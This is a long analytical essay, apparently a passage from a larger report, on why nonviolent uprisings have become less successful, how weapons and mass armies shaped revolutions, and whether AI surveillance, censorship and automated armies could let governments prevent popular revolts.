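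South Korea is also the best evidence against him. In the winter of 2016–17, enormous crowds demanded the removal of President Park Geun-hye, and parliament impeached her. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, people rushed to the National Assembly within hours, and he later lost office too. These were not popular revolutions, since legislators and judges removed both presidents by legal means and the crowds did not try to replace the economic system. But competitive, overworked people still turned out against a ruler.

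Beissinger's surveys of participants in uprisings in Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia raise a similar problem for Han. Beissinger told Maisano that educated professionals and service workers were overrepresented, and these are roughly the people Han should expect to be too busy improving themselves to revolt. This doesn't refute Han, because the three countries' economies were very different from South Korea's. But at most, his argument explains why so few people in rich countries try to overthrow capitalism, and their ability to vote is a simpler explanation for that.

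### Weaker movements

Uprisings against particular rulers have become more common, but fewer of them succeed. Chenoweth attributes the failures mostly to changes in the movements themselves, starting with a halving of average participation since the 1990s. Smaller crowds disrupt less and have fewer personal ties to officials.

Chenoweth also thinks that movements rely too much on marches and too little on strikes. A march is easy to improvise, but a general strike can impose larger costs and win concessions sooner. In February 2020, for example, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government shut all but three of the crossings. That was a much smaller demand than removing a government, though. Chenoweth doesn't give figures for how the mix of marches and strikes has changed, so this explanation is plausible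 but hard to check.

Many recent movements also lack organisations that can plan and negotiate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains why in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange transport, food and loudspeakers for about a quarter of a million people without the internet. That work left them with a group that could settle disagreements, take decisions and bargain with the government. In 2013, protesters in Istanbul used social media to assemble a huge occupation of Gezi Park within days, but they had no accepted way to choose negotiators or to change tactics once the government responded. Tufekci argues that a large march is now weaker evidence that its organisers can do other difficult things, because it may only show that a message spread quickly.

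People can still organise in the digital age. In Sudan in 2019, professional associations and unions helped bring down Omar al-Bashir. But if the internet lets people skip the slow work of organising, more of them probably will.

Easier mobilisation could lower the success rate without weakening any movement that would have existed anyway. Suppose that a decade has 60 uprisings and half of them succeed. In the next decade, social media makes it possible to launch another 36, mostly small and badly prepared, and only one in ten of these succeeds. The overall success rate falls from 50% to 35% and the average uprising gets smaller, even though the original 60 would still succeed half the time. These numbers are invented, apart from the totals of 60 and 96, which match Chenoweth's counts for the 2000s and 2010s. A fall of roughly the observed size could therefore come entirely from additional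 weak attempts. Ruling this out would require comparing campaigns of similar size and organisation across decades.

Chenoweth's last explanation is that more nonviolent movements now have a violent fringe. Between 30% and 35% had one from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s. Street fighting gives the government an excuse for a crackdown and makes the protesters look less like innocent victims. But failure may also lead to violence. Beissinger told Maisano that some uprisings turned to riots because large peaceful crowds had already failed to move more repressive governments. In Kyiv in 2014, peaceful crowds could not dislodge Viktor Yanukovych, and he fell only after the protests turned violent.

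### A statistical test

Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, tried to test several of these explanations together in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (2023). He compared nonviolent campaigns in 1945–1999 with those in 2000–2013, using a version of Chenoweth's data with one entry for each year of a campaign. The percentages below are shares of those campaign-years.

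| Measure | 1945–1999 | 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of participants | 581,000 | 155,000 |
| Kinds of social diversity among participants, out of nine | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Campaign grew after repression | 61% | 39% |
| Some of the security forces defected | 25% | 14% |
| Campaign kept nonviolent discipline | 79% | 86% |
| Other countries imposed sanctions | 24% | 21% |

Chenoweth argues that campaigns became smaller and less diverse. However, a few giant campaigns raise the earlier average size, and the figures don't adjust for population. Defections also fell by almost half, which matters a great deal if uprisings succeed largely by winning over soldiers and police.

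Holmberg's finding that discipline rose is compatible with Chenoweth's claim about violent fringes, although he presents them as opposites. He counts a campaign as disciplined if it had no violent fringe or clearly rejected the one it had, so a disciplined campaign can still have a fringe. His data also end in 2013, and about a third of the later entries have no value for discipline.

Holmberg then estimated which factors predicted success in each period. Before 2000, defection by security forces multiplied the odds of success by about 11 and nonviolent discipline by about 12, while the number of participants had no clear effect. From 2000 on, each doubling of the number of participants multiplied the odds by 2.3, and neither defection nor discipline had a clear effect. He concludes that lower participation and fewer defections caused the decline in success.

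The regressions are too fragile to support this. The later one has only 84 observations for 13 explanatory factors and regional controls. It implies that growth after repression multiplies the odds of success by more than 10,000, a figure that Holmberg himself doubts and that probably reflects the small sample. With so little data, the unclear result for defection doesn't show that defection stopped mattering. The estimate is still positive, at about 3, and he didn't test whether it differs from the earlier one.

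He also used likelihood-ratio tests to rank the groups of factors by importance. These tests are valid only if one model contains all the terms of the other, but the code in his appendix compares models that don't meet this condition. He couldn't test two of Chenoweth's four explanations because the data had no usable information on strikes or social media.

The simple averages are more useful than the regressions, but they don't show whether smaller crowds and fewer defections result from poor organisation, better government defences, or both.

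### Governments that learned

Smart repression means weakening a movement without the open violence that might win it sympathy and bring more people onto the streets. Chenoweth describes governments that infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. They also jail prominent opponents, blame foreign conspiracies and seek diplomatic cover from powerful allies. Beissinger adds that governments have learned to control where crowds gather and wait for them to tire.

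Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned in this way but finds changes in the movements a more convincing explanation. Observers called the regimes of Mubarak in Egypt and al-Bashir in Sudan immovable until crowds brought them down, then decided they had been weak all along. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular regime is too strong to fall, but a weak argument against the idea that governments have learned.

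It is also hard to tell whether a movement failed because it was weak or because the government was clever, because governments can weaken movements. Infiltrators cause splits, provocateurs create violent fringes, and arrests keep people at home. A researcher who counted only the results would record a divided, violent and small movement. Holmberg's finding that campaigns less often grew after repression fits with governments having become more careful, but weaker movements could produce the same pattern. I would put more weight on smart repression than Chenoweth does, but the data don't show how much more.

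Weaker foreign pressure is a less convincing cause. Chenoweth discusses Daniel Ritter's argument that autocrats with Western allies had to appear to respect human rights, which made them vulnerable to peaceful crowds. In 2011, for instance, Egypt's army was very sensitive to American scrutiny. If so, a less active United States would lead to more brutality. But the United States has also helped install many dictators, and Chenoweth thinks foreign governments usually matter less than participation and defections. In Holmberg's figures, sanctions were almost as common after 2000 as before, though the figures end before the later 2010s.

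In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman find that recent dictators have tended to kill and imprison fewer opponents than earlier ones, and to imitate democracy more. In their model, most citizens can't observe directly whether the ruler is competent, but a small elite can. The ruler can buy the elite's silence, censor what it says, broadcast propaganda or pay for enough police to defeat a revolt. Open terror undermines the first three methods, because people may infer that a ruler who needs it is governing badly.

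This theory is better at explaining why people don't rebel than why uprisings fail, because people who believe that their ruler is competent won't rise up. Propaganda might also keep an uprising small by keeping part of the public loyal, but it evidently doesn't work everywhere, because uprisings have become more frequent. Where it fails, rulers can still return to force, as Lukashenko did in Belarus in 2020.

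### Which causes are older than AI

AI did not cause social revolutions to fade, because all the causes were in place by the mid-1990s. Much of what weakened uprisings also happened too early for AI to have caused it. Participation was already falling in the 2000s, and the decline in defections appears in data that end in 2013. Face recognition based on neural networks only became accurate around 2014, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Simpler digital surveillance may have contributed to the failures of the 2010s, but AI can explain only a small part of them.

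AI could still strengthen some of these causes, most clearly smart repression. Finding organisers, running false accounts and reading intercepted messages all take skilled staff, which limits how many movements a government can handle at once. AI could ease that limit, which also applies to propaganda and censorship. Its effect on organisation is less certain, because it could make it even easier to gather a crowd without a plan, or it could do some of the planning that loose networks tend to skip.

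Strikes are different, because a movement that has neglected them can take them up again as long as the government and employers need its members' work. AI that replaced their labour would remove that option.

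## Have new weapons ended popular uprisings before?

New weapons have made some ways of revolting hopeless, but they have not ended popular revolution. Friedrich Engels, in his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, argued that modern rifles and railways had made barricade fighting largely obsolete. Fifty years later George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, feared that nuclear weapons might leave ordinary people with no power to revolt. Crowds have brought down dozens of governments since then, usually because soldiers refused to use their far better weapons against them. This history is reassuring about AI only if future weapons still need soldiers to operate them.

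### Cheap weapons and large armies

Orwell thought that despots tend to rule when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the flintlock musket, which people could make almost anywhere, with the success of the American and French revolutions. Rifles were more complicated, but rebels could still smuggle them in. He argued that every later advance in weaponry favoured governments over individuals, and that the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries had the industry to build, might complete this shift.

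The sociologist Stanislav Andreski set out a different theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that economic power ultimately derives from the ability to use violence, so whoever controls armed force nearly always ends up at the top of society. His best-known idea is the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a state arms and needs for its wars. When the ratio is high, ordinary people can demand something in return for fighting and society tends to become more equal, but when a few specialists do the fighting, they can keep everyone else down. Andreski also considered how easily armed men could suppress unarmed ones, and by 1954 he thought modern transport and communications had made it "fairly easy" to hold down even the whole world's population.

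Orwell's rule concerns the weapons that rebels can get, while Andreski's ratio concerns how many soldiers rulers need. In the Second World War, the weapons favoured governments, since no rebel could build a bomber. But governments also needed millions of soldiers and had to keep them reasonably willing, which gave ordinary people some leverage. AI could reverse both conditions if drones become cheap enough for rebels while governments need fewer and fewer troops.

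Orwell's fear that the atomic bomb would leave people unable to revolt has not come true. Social revolutions peaked during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union collapsed with thousands of nuclear warheads in its arsenal. A ruler can't use such a weapon on a crowd in his own capital. A weapon can therefore add greatly to a state's power over other states while adding little to its power over its own public.

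### Did guns bring democracy?

Some writers on AI use the theory to explain the history of democracy. In Athens and the Roman Republic, citizens fought the wars and shared in government. Later, armoured horsemen dominated the battlefield, and because their training and equipment were very expensive, aristocrats ruled. Guns then returned the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men. A knight in a castle could no longer rely on defeating a peasant revolt or Napoleon's armies. On this account, robot soldiers would reverse the effect of guns, because even an unpopular government could produce armed force.

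Critics of this history point out that the dates fit badly. Longbows, pikes and guns had broken the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, nearly three centuries before the American and French revolutions, and Louis XIV ruled as an absolute monarch in the age of the musket. Athens fits badly too. Its heavy infantry were trained men who could afford their own armour, which makes them more like a middle class than an interchangeable mass. Its navy depended on skilled rowers, many of them poor. Both groups fit the idea that a state has to listen to the people it needs in war, but neither supports the idea that cheap weapons and large numbers of untrained people produce democracy. Also, only about 10% to 20% of the people living in Athens were citizens.

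In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured how many people governments mobilised. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and compared the years when those countries were at war.

| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
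| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew throughout the age of the musket, but the share of the population serving in them hardly changed until the twentieth century. Onorato and colleagues attribute the change to railways. Before trains, soldiers could walk to a battle, but someone had to carry their supplies or they had to live off the land, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Trains removed that limit. After 1859, when France became the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in them was two percentage points higher. That share fell by about as much after 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical.

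They found no clear change after 1789, which weakens accounts that give Napoleon's armies a large role. The French revolutionaries' mass levy of 1793 was a brief emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to a form of conscription that let rich men pay others to serve for them.

These comparisons suggest that governments needed mass armies for only about a century. They can't show that railways or missiles caused the whole of each change, because few great-power wars took place after 1970 and the two world wars account for much of the twentieth-century increase. After 1970, democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe, and unarmed uprisings were most successful in the 1990s. If political power simply followed military participation, the public should have become much weaker over this period.

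### Votes for soldiers

Mass armies may still have helped people win rights they kept afterwards. The historian Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, argues that both world wars widened the franchise because governments had to reward soldiers and their families. Britain introduced universal conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1918. But Prussia had universal conscription from 1813 and kept an electoral system weighted towards the rich until 1918. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874 and held no national elections for another three decades.

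In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues studied statistics on conscription and suffrage around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. They found that conscription made a country more likely to extend the vote to more men, but that its relationship with democracy is more complicated than people commonly believe.

Ingesson and colleagues distinguish two ways this could work. Rulers might offer the vote in exchange for military service, because soldiers would have reason to doubt that a rich elite would keep paying them after the war, and a vote is harder to take back than a promise of money. Or rulers might extend the vote because they fear the conscripts, since conscription arms members of the public who could turn on the government. The finding about male suffrage fits the first explanation well, since men were the ones who served and a bargain over service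 should lead specifically to votes for men.

Fear of revolution also has good support as an explanation for wider suffrage. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government was likely to feel. They found robust evidence that this threat led to wider suffrage, and some evidence that war did. Both explanations could be true, and automated armies would weaken both pressures on governments to share power. A government that doesn't need soldiers has no reason to bargain for them, and it doesn't have to arm its potential opponents.

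Military service has also brought some groups far more rights than others. Yagil Levy argues that groups differ in their ability to turn service into rights, and he treats the participation ratio as only one of five factors. More than a million Indians served in the First World War without winning self-government, and Black American veterans came home to segregation. The rewards also don't have to include democracy. Onorato and colleagues note that the Chinese Communists raised their army in the 1940s after abolishing landlords' privileges, which gave peasants more equal standing but no free elections.

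Research that Onorato and colleagues cite links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a steep fall in the share of income going to the rich. But some of that fall may have come from the destruction of capital, which would have happened even if soldiers had no bargaining power.

### Engels on the barricades

Engels, who had taken part in the revolutions of 1848–49, wrote in 1895 about why some of the uprisings in cities had succeeded against their own government's troops. He thought rebels had almost never beaten an army in direct combat, and had seldom expected to. He described a barricade as "a means of shaking the steadfastness of the military". It kept soldiers facing people they might sympathise with, and if it stood long enough, the troops wavered or their officers lost their nerve.

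In February 1848, an uprising in Paris succeeded after a civic guard stood between the rebels and the army and its half-heartedness spread to the troops. In June, the same guard opposed a second uprising from the start, and that one failed. Engels thought that by 1849 barricades had lost their power to sway soldiers, who now saw looters and subversives behind them instead of "the people". Officers had also learned to go around barricades through gardens and houses.

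Technology then made things worse for the rebels. The army's new magazine rifle fired four times as far as the musket of 1848, ten times as fast and ten times as accurately. One modern shell could destroy the best barricade. The army could use railways to more than double a city's garrison in a day. In 1848 rebels had made their own ammunition from powder and lead, but the new guns needed factory-made cartridges, and each type fit only its own weapon. The new districts of big cities had long, straight, wide streets, which gave the army a clear field of fire.

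Orwell considered the rifle a democratic weapon, whereas Engels thought it had helped to doom urban uprisings. Both can be right, because they had different kinds of fighting in mind. Orwell's examples included the Boers and the Moroccans, who could hide in open country and smuggle in supplies. A crowd in Berlin had nowhere to retreat to and faced an army with its depots nearby. A weapon that helps rural guerrillas resist a distant empire may therefore be of little use to people trying to overthrow a government close by.

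Engels still thought revolution was possible, but he expected street fighting to come later in it, with larger forces that would attack instead of sheltering behind a barricade. In the meantime, he wanted German socialists to keep winning votes, which had risen from 102,000 in 1871 to almost 1.8 million. The versions printed in 1895 left out some of his more militant remarks, including one about keeping the movement's strength intact "until the decisive day". *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895* warns against treating the text as his political testament.

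He also wrote that shooting a party of millions out of existence would be "too much even for all the magazine rifles of Europe and America". He finished by comparing the socialists to the early Christians, who had filled whole legions of the Roman army. Since Germany conscripted its young men, a party that kept growing would eventually have many supporters in the army.

### Moscow, Petrograd and 1989

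The Moscow rising of December 1905 went much as Engels would have predicted. Workers built barricades and held parts of the city for more than a week. The authorities distrusted much of the local garrison, so they brought the Semyonovsky Guards from St Petersburg by train and shelled the working-class district of Presnya. About a thousand people died, and the rising was defeated. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism, still thought the rebels' small, mobile squads had shown that Engels's view needed revising.

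Twelve years later the army was just as well armed, and the government fell within days. In February 1917, by the Russian calendar, crowds filled Petrograd, as St Petersburg was then called, and on the 26th troops shot dozens of people. The next morning soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, some of whom had done the shooting, mutinied and killed their commander. Most of the garrison, which had well over 150,000 men, soon joined them. The revolutionaries now had the magazine rifles and factory-made cartridges that had put civilians at a disadvantage. The tsar sent more troops by rail, but they never attacked the city.

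The First World War had a lot to do with this, because it had filled the garrison with recent conscripts who dreaded being sent to the front. According to Left Voice, a socialist publication, Engels had predicted a huge war ending in "universal exhaustion" and "crowns rolling into the gutters". Railways and mass conscription had strengthened governments against barricades, but they also let governments fight a war large enough to turn their own soldiers against them.

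By 1989 the crowds in most of eastern Europe no longer tried to fight. About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, past police, soldiers and factory militia who had prepared for a crackdown, and nobody gave the order to fire. In Romania the army did shoot protesters, first in Timișoara and then in Bucharest, until it changed sides on 22 December and the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled. In Beijing that spring, crowds blocked the first columns of troops for days. The Chinese government then brought in units from other parts of the country, which killed at least several hundred people and cleared Tiananmen Square in early June.

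All three governments had tanks and automatic rifles, so weapons can't explain why two fell and the third survived. These cases fit Engels's view that barricades had worked by shaking soldiers' loyalty better than they fit the idea that civilians had caught up with armies. Unarmed crowds could shake that loyalty without a barricade, and they may have done it better, since they gave the troops less reason to be afraid.

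### Weapons that need no soldiers

Engels was mostly right about barricades, so people do not always overestimate new weapons. AI may also differ from the earlier weapons in this history, which all needed someone to fire them. Rifles and artillery made soldiers more powerful but did not make them more likely to obey orders.

Even so, weapons that only reduce the number of soldiers needed can decide whether an uprising succeeds. Suppose a government has 100,000 soldiers, of whom 10,000 would fire on a crowd while the rest stay in barracks. The government falls if suppressing an uprising takes 20,000 soldiers, but survives if better weapons cut that number to 5,000, even though no more soldiers are willing to fire. Rulers have long tried to get the same effect by choosing their men carefully, for instance by recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. James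 gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from Russia's outlying regions to fight in Ukraine and has largely spared the residents of Moscow and St Petersburg.

Leaving reluctant soldiers in barracks has always been risky because they also have guns, which soldiers in Petrograd used against the government. If machines obeyed whoever was in charge, an army of them would remove this risk, because there would be no soldiers who might join the crowd. No earlier weapon did that, so the fact that popular revolutions continued after the invention of the rifle, the tank and the bomb is only weak evidence that they would continue after AI replaces human labour. It is better evidence that they can still happen with current AI, because governments still need soldiers.

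The most serious objection is that firepower alone has rarely been enough to hold a country. The hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept the government, and those who don't can sabotage whatever the occupier came for. A government facing mass protests at home can face much the same problem. Supporters of the theory reply that rulers would need less acceptance if they only wanted mines and automated factories, which robots could guard. Critics doubt that any practical number of robots could protect such sites from a hostile population unless the rulers were prepared to kill or drive out everyone nearby.

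Governments have usually stopped short of killing on such a scale partly because they needed people to work and pay taxes, and partly because they needed other people to do the killing. Both were true when past occupations failed, but labour-replacing AI could change that.

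## Can surveillance and persuasion stop an uprising before it starts?

Current AI can probably stop some uprisings early, mostly by helping police find the people who would start them. In China, local governments that had bought more face recognition saw smaller surges of unrest in the 2010s. But China's surveillance didn't prevent protests in more than a dozen cities in November 2022, and police mainly used it afterwards to identify the protesters. There is less evidence about persuasion. AI can change people's minds in experiments, but nobody has shown that it can make them loyal to a government they hate.

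### Why people stay at home

Removing a bad government benefits everyone, including people who took no risk to remove it. Suppose a better government would be worth $10,000 to each citizen, and one more protester raises the chance of getting it by one in a million. That protester's expected gain from joining is one cent. If joining also carries a 1% risk of a punishment as bad as losing $100,000, the expected cost is $1,000. A selfish citizen would stay home and hope that others go. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied it to revolts.

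The size of the grievance barely affects this calculation. If the government were ten times worse, the expected gain would still be only ten cents. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) defends this point and argues that there is no consistent link between how deprived people are and how likely they are to overthrow their rulers. Tullock concluded that the people who do take part mostly expect a private reward, such as a post in the new government. He therefore thought that nearly all overthrows were coups, and that a dictator should worry much more about his own officials than about the public.

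This can't be the full explanation, because crowds have removed many rulers. Apolte adds that some people value taking part for its own sake, for instance to have been present at a historic moment, and they get this reward even if the uprising fails. People may also misjudge the odds. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes from surveys in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. But they answered after they had won, so they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

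### One hundred people in a square

Even people who want to protest usually don't want to do it alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. At the threshold, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. The costs fall as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant.

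His example is a square with 100 people in it. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody would join.

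The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey would find hardly any difference in their opinions. It is therefore risky to infer that people are content because a square is quiet, or that they are unusually angry because there is a riot.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. The share at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. With some distributions, a small change in the spread of thresholds can greatly change the crowd's final size. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is slightly above, nearly all of them do.

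Luck matters too. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a large city whose people have the same even spread of thresholds as the first crowd. About half of these crowds will produce no rioters or only one. In 37% of cases nobody has a threshold of 0, and in another 14% exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1. So a government that has seen several protests fail to grow can't be sure the next one will fail too.

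People also pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and someone else will join once half the crowd has. If 15 of the rioters are among this person's 20 friends, and each friend counts double, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

These jumps come partly from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. In the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, one person who joins on impulse is enough to restart the riot. A real crowd contains many impulsive people, so police can't count on stopping a riot by removing one well-chosen person.

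### Why revolutions surprise everyone

When people hide their political opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, nobody knows how much visible opposition it would take for others to join in. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes each person as weighing the rewards and punishments for publicly supporting one side against the discomfort of lying about what they think. Many people may hate a government and still praise it because everyone around them does, and their praise helps convince others that the government is popular. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead a few people to speak up, which makes it safer for others to do so, and public support for the government may collapse within weeks.

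Like Tullock, Kuran assumes that individuals ignore their own tiny effect on the outcome. But in Tullock's theory, people join the winning side as soon as they would gain more by doing so, whatever they privately believe. Kuran assumes that people also care about their integrity, so the ruler's sincere supporters are the last to switch sides. This fits Iran, where some of the shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk to themselves even after he had lost power.

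Some of the people he cites as surprised had every reason to predict correctly. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah left Iran, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive the unrest, and as late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the coming revolution in Russia. Two days before the monarchy fell, the tsarina dismissed the strikers in Petrograd as hooligans who would probably have stayed at home in colder weather.

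The collapse of East Germany is a well-documented example of such a cascade. Lohmann, a political scientist, traces it through thirteen Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989, which peaked at more than 300,000 people on 6 November. Each week, people who had stayed at home learned from the turnout how many others shared their views, and they also learned that the police had let the demonstrators go home.

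Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance. Any sudden revolution seems to confirm it, and any long calm could mean either that people are content or that they are hiding their anger. But the theory explains why a government might want AI. Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that if people had their preferences written on their foreheads, we would have no trouble seeing when they were about to topple a ruler. A surveillance system is partly an attempt to learn those preferences before other citizens do.

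### What AI could change in the crowd

In the square with 100 people, police could, for example, detain the person with a threshold of 20 beforehand. The riot would then stop at 20 people, because the next person is waiting for 21. AI could help identify such people from their past protests, messages and contacts. It would work best on known activists, because the ordinary people who turn a small protest into a large one may have no record.

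AI could also raise everyone's thresholds. If each of the 100 people wants one more companion than before, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody goes first. Face recognition might raise thresholds by removing some of the safety in numbers. In 1989 the police couldn't identify most of the people in a crowd of 70,000, but a modern camera network might identify many of them afterwards. The police still couldn't jail them all, so a very large crowd would keep some of its protection.

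Apolte's version of the model gives a rough idea of how much fear could matter. Its tipping point is the share of potential rebels that people must expect to turn against the government before disloyalty spreads to everyone. Solving his equation for people who protest for its own sake puts the tipping point at √(1 − G/πC), where G is the satisfaction of taking part, C is the severity of punishment, and π is the probability that the government survives if nobody rebels. If G is three-quarters of πC, the tipping point is 50%. Doubling the severity of punishment raises it to 79%. The exact numbers depend on his assumption that fear varies evenly across the population, but they show that a government can make a cascade much less likely without making protest unthinkable.

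A third approach is to hide the crowd from people who might join it. Censors can delete videos of a protest or bury them under other material. If 40 people are in the square but everyone else can see only 20, someone who would join only a crowd of at least 40 stays at home.

Persuading very few people could have a large effect. If propaganda convinced the five people with thresholds of 30 to 34 that the government deserved their support, the riot would stop at 30 people, and another 65 who still wanted to join never would. Again, the example exaggerates what a government can achieve, because it doesn't know who those five people are. It would have to persuade a large part of the public and hope that the five were among them.

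All of these methods can also backfire. Thresholds depend on what people gain from protesting as well as on what they risk, and an unjust arrest can make them angrier. In the earlier crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, one person acts alone. If the police beat this person in front of the others, and the sight lowers everyone's threshold by one, the two people who were waiting for two rioters now need only one. They join, and all 100 end up rioting.

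Something similar may have happened online in Saudi Arabia. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) summarises a study by Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel of well-known activists whom the Saudi government had imprisoned or tortured. After their release, these likely leaders of an uprising criticised the government less. But when the arrests became public, Google searches for their names rose sharply, and their followers, some of whom might have joined an uprising, became more hostile to the government.

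Digital surveillance may provoke less anger than an informer or an arrest, because people rarely notice it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, studied this with two survey experiments in China that had more than 2,000 respondents. They expect people's reactions to depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether people realise that the state wants it for control. But surveillance can't deter people from protesting if they don't know about it.

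### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most careful evidence on AI and unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. They also found about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies, among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

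When a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their new recruits had desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more AI. Thunder, rain and wind affect whether people protest on a given day, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and local officials can't control them.

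One standard deviation more AI in security agencies reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by roughly half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools didn't clearly reduce it, as it should have if the result merely reflected well-run local governments that liked new technology.

The one-quarter figure is very uncertain, with a statistical margin of error that runs from almost no effect to about half. Although the weather was effectively random, AI purchases weren't, so places that bought a lot may have differed in other ways the researchers couldn't measure.

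AI also seems to have reduced surges of unrest more than the usual level of unrest. In a quarter with average weather, an extra standard deviation of AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The data therefore don't show that AI made most places calmer in ordinary times, though places that expected trouble may have bought more of it, which could hide an effect.

Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for aid or a policy change, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The results for protests alone were similar. But very few local protests are attempts to overthrow a government, so the study is better evidence about the small disturbances that might grow into an uprising than about uprisings. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, and their data end before the largest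 recent test of that stability.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared how six surveillance systems operate in practice. These included China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags residents of Xinjiang for investigation, and Russia's Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. The other four came from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. The researchers found governments in both democracies and dictatorships using administrative data for policing and punishment, and staff ignoring the rules for human oversight. This helps explain how a system built to catch criminals could be used against protesters, but they didn't measure whether any of the six reduced unrest.

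### Arrests instead of public services

A government that can't tell its enemies from everyone else may have to keep everyone fairly content. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million might start an uprising. If officials don't know who they are, spending $100 per resident on better public services costs $100 million. If surveillance identifies them, the government could watch or jail each one for $10,000, a total of $10 million.

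Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, theorized that digital surveillance lets a dictator identify radical opponents, so he can repress a few people instead of providing benefits to the whole population. Xu tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places that adopted surveillance with changes in other places over the same period. The published version (2021) reports that arrests of political activists increased and the provision of public goods fell.

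This design assumes that the places it compares would have changed in similar ways without surveillance, which is hard to verify. Officials may have adopted surveillance because they already planned to become more repressive. Some public services may have worsened simply because security took a larger share of the budget. Xu studied digital surveillance in general, so AI might have a larger or smaller effect.

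Even so, Xu's finding matters more to whether AI makes revolution less likely than a similar finding about protests would, because a decline in public services is one of the few visible signs that the public has lost bargaining power. If Xu is right, people who never considered protesting were worse off because the government got better at finding those who did.

### What censors delete, and what they miss

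China's censors leave some criticism of the government online. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites. They collected the posts before the censors could act, then checked which ones had disappeared. As Karpa and colleagues explain, censors concentrated on posts that might help people act together. Complaints about officials often stayed up, which let the central government learn about problems and about corrupt local officials.

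This makes sense in a threshold model. Someone who reads an angry post about a mayor learns that one person is unhappy, but someone who sees a video of a crowd outside the mayor's office learns that it might be safe to join. The censors seem to want to keep people from learning how many others would act, even when those people can see that others are dissatisfied.

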